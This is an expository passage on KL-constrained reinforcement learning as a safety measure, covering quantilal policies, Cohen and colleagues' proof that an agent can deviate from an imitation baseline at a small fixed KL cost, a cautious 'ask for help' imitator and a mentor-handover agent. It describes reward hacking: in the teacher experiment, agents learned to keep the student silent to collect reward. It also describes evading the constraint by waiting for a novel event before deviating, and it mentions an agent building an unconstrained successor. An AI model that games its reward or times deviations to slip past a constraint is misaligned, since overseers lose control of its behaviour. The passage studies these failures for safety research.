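Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and an earlier essay, applies the idea to Markov decision processes. In these models an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state may carry a hidden penalty. The designers know only that the average penalty under a reference policy is at most η. The policy with the best guarantee, which Kosoy calls quantilal, maximizes

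expected reward − η × largest ratio

The ratio for a state is the share of time the policy spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there. Discounting makes later time count less.

Suppose a warehouse robot's reference policy spends 90 percent of its time in the aisles (reward 0), 9 percent at the packing station (reward 0.5) and 1 percent at the loading dock (reward 1), and that η is 0.02. The following guarantees apply if the robot can divide its time freely.

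| Policy | Expected reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.055 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 90% packing station, 10% loading dock | 0.55 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Always at the loading dock | 1 | 100 | −1 |

The second policy is the quantilal one. A real robot has to cross the aisles to reach the dock, so it can't divide its time freely, and the best policy is no longer just a top fraction of the reference distribution. Kosoy proves that a program can still compute this policy exactly in polynomial time. If the discount rate is constant, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose randomly between actions.

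This largely solves the compounding problem for harms that show up in a state. In the fraud example, the cap applies directly to the state in which the money is gone, however many steps lead there. If the harm lies in the pattern of transfers, the state has to record every earlier transfer. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible histories. The method also assumes that the designers know the environment and the reference policy exactly.

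### When the base model only imitates a person

Developers who want a trusted person as the reference usually have only a model that predicts what the person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL limit is then unreliable for an advanced agent, even if the person is entirely trustworthy. In a situation not covered by its training data, a careful predictor is uncertain how the person would act, so it leaves some probability on things the person would never do, which an optimizer can exploit.

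The problem arises because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart, but KL divergence has no such limit. For example, suppose a biased coin landing heads stands for a disaster that the person never causes. The base model gives heads a probability of 1 percent, and the optimized policy gives it 2 percent.

| Comparison | KL (nats) |
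|---|---|
| Person, relative to the base model | 0.010 |
| Optimized policy, relative to the base model | 0.004 |
| Optimized policy, relative to the person | Infinite |

The person and the policy are both very close to the base model, but the policy does something the person never would. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the first number in the table but can leave the third infinite.

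### A one-time price for switching

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could be generating the person's actions and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then updates the weights as it observes the person. No computer can run it, but it is a model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

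According to the theorem, once some event occurs for the first time, a policy can score almost as well as an unrestricted optimizer while its KL divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and the target score, but not on how long the policy keeps acting afterwards.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that might describe the person. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs and then maximizes the reward.
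2. The second program is only k bits longer, where k covers the descriptions and a constant. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ times that of the first.
3. Until the event occurs, the two programs make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights.
4. When it occurs, programs that now maximize the reward hold at least about 2⁻ᵏ of the total weight. The predictor therefore gives every sequence of reward-maximizing actions at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the optimizer does.

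The KL divergence is then at most k × ln 2. If k is 100 bits, the limit is about 69 nats, however many actions the agent then takes. An agent with a smaller budget can switch some of the time. If the predictor gives the switch a probability of exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent switch about 15 percent of the time. A likelihood-ratio cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, on the whole interaction would keep the probability of switching below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

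The agent can also wait until something new happens before it deviates from the predictor. The total KL divergence is the divergence before that event plus the expected divergence after it, so an agent that imitates the predictor exactly until the event still has its whole KL budget when the event happens.

More training data makes the switch only slightly harder. Reaching step t is an unprecedented event, and describing it takes about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits. Going from a million steps of data to a trillion raises this from about 29 to 51 bits, which adds 15 nats to the limit. A patient agent can do better by waiting for a step with an unusually short description, such as step 10¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That result is of little use for predicting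 what an agent with a deadline can do, because some of these events are extremely far in the future.

The limit is low only if the reward has a short description. A reward model with billions of parameters may not have one, and then the theorem allows a switch only at an enormous KL divergence. But the agent doesn't need to maximize the reward exactly if some simple behaviour already scores well.

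Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could cause a disaster 10 percent of the time even if the reference policy never does, whereas a finite KL divergence would rule that disaster out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that are optimal for the proxy reward.

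### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to see whether anything similar happens in practice. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the base model for the teacher. After each student reply, another model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

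The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but couldn't find a workable strength. Once the agent found a profitable strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard limit into the network, which set the share of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it collected much less reward than the others.

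The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 8, a 256-token conversation fits six delighted replies, which earn at most 6, or 32 empty ones, which earn 16. The agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat budget was too small for that, and agents with it couldn't reliably keep the student silent, but they used almost all of it trying.

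Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, the base model predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost none. This is a small-scale example of the one-time increase in KL divergence that the theorem describes.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the policy with less optimization.

| Comparison | Less optimized policy is better | Less optimized policy is more complex or unpredictable |
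|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment directly supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern while keeping the KL divergence small. It provides less direct evidence that the imitator gives this pattern more probability than real teachers would. A policy that always fell silent could stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model fell silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count how often this happens in real conversations. Mixtral also learned from a mixture of texts rather than from one trusted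 teacher, so some of the silence could come from broken transcripts in its training data.

Two parts of the theory remain untested. First, the new behaviour in the proof is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happens to score well. Second, the agents didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The student may also have made the exploit easier, since it was the same model, sampled with very little randomness, and a human student would probably have asked what was wrong.

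In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter questioned whether imitation generalizes less well than reward. The commenter argued that if an agent can infer from past rewards what to aim for in a new situation, it should usually be able to infer from past behaviour what is normal there. Another replied that rewards generalize further, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that person would never have taken. This seems right for goals with a clear outcome, but it also means that the imitation constraint rules out some of the most useful behaviour.

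A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes that fool a classifier. The commenter suggested checking KL at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation, because "the teacher said nothing" would look odd in a summary. Nobody in the discussion had tested this. A KL limit measured against the real person would cover every scale, but developers can't compute one.

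### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence of an interaction, because the average per token can look harmless. A limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total fixed, this average halved, but the agents didn't behave more normally. The teacher's lines were empty about as often as before with 10 nats, and more often with 20 nats.

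A budget that grows with length is looser still. At 0.05 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer can use up to 50 nats, which is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the base model shows it only twice in 10²² answers.

Enforcing the limit at every token prevents a large early divergence from the base model, but it doesn't prevent the drift. Suppose the base model has a one in 10,000 chance of falling permanently silent at each step. A limit of 0.05 nats lets the policy raise this to about 1.3 percent, which increases the chance of falling silent within 100 steps from 1 to 73 percent. After that, the policy doesn't need to diverge any further, because the base model stays silent on its own.

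According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work on preference training of language models did set a target for total KL. It adjusted the penalty after each update, making it stronger when the measured KL was too high. Each adjustment was at most 2 percent, so a tenfold increase took at least 116 updates. If an agent suddenly discovered an exploit, its KL could therefore stay far above the target for a while. The lecture also shows a training run with no KL penalty and describes its KL curve as healthy, so the paper's statement that all leading language models use KL regularization is too broad.

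### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the base model, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses about the person. The cautious one keeps only the credible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

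Suppose three credible hypotheses describe how a nurse would treat a patient, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Action | First | Second | Third | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the standard dose | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Give ten times the dose | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.4 |

If the first hypothesis is true, the nurse never gives the tenfold dose. An optimizer with a KL budget of one nat relative to the average could still give it 48 percent of the time. Measured against the lowest probabilities instead, the KL divergence would be infinite if the optimizer gave the dose even once in a billion cases.

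As long as the true hypothesis is among the credible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person does. Because replacing the person's probabilities with smaller ones can only increase the measured KL, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

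Whether the true hypothesis stays on the list depends on a threshold α. The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If describing the person takes 1,000 bits and δ is 1 percent, this guarantee requires α to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. With an α that small, the list is very long at first, and the imitator asks for help often.

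The imitator asks less often as it learns. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so that probability must approach zero. But it could fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop entirely.

The optimizer must also be able to decline to act. In the nurse example, the three actions have a combined probability of 0.6, so any policy that always acts has a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats would force the optimizer to ask for help some of the time.

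The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. An ensemble of models could replace the list of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless developers have a strong argument that it covers everything the person might plausibly do. They also accept that the constraint could limit a system capable of more than any human. They aim for "decently superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

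### Handing over in new situations

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a later proposal, drops the KL limit and instead discourages the agent from trying new things. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it could, by its own estimate, lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L at 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

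The proof relies on the same property of the predictor that caused the trouble with KL limits. After any new event, the predictor still gives weight to a range of programs, including some in which the event leads to a reward of −L forever. If L is at least 2ᵏ times some constant, where k is the number of bits needed to describe an event, the optimizing part of the agent never causes that event before a mentor has. If the mentors are themselves short programs, which human mentors are not, the agent never takes an action that all of them would rule out.

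The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor. It sometimes explores by following a mentor for a period, and the probability of starting such a period falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step one million. The expected number of handovers for safety is also finite, but the proven limit grows in proportion to L. Protecting against an event with a 30-bit description requires L to be at least a billion times the constant, so the limit on handovers is very large too.

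Like the cautious imitator, the exact agent is impossible to compute. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids achievements that are simple to describe but that no mentor has managed. The mentors have to remain safe even in situations that the agent or another mentor has created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
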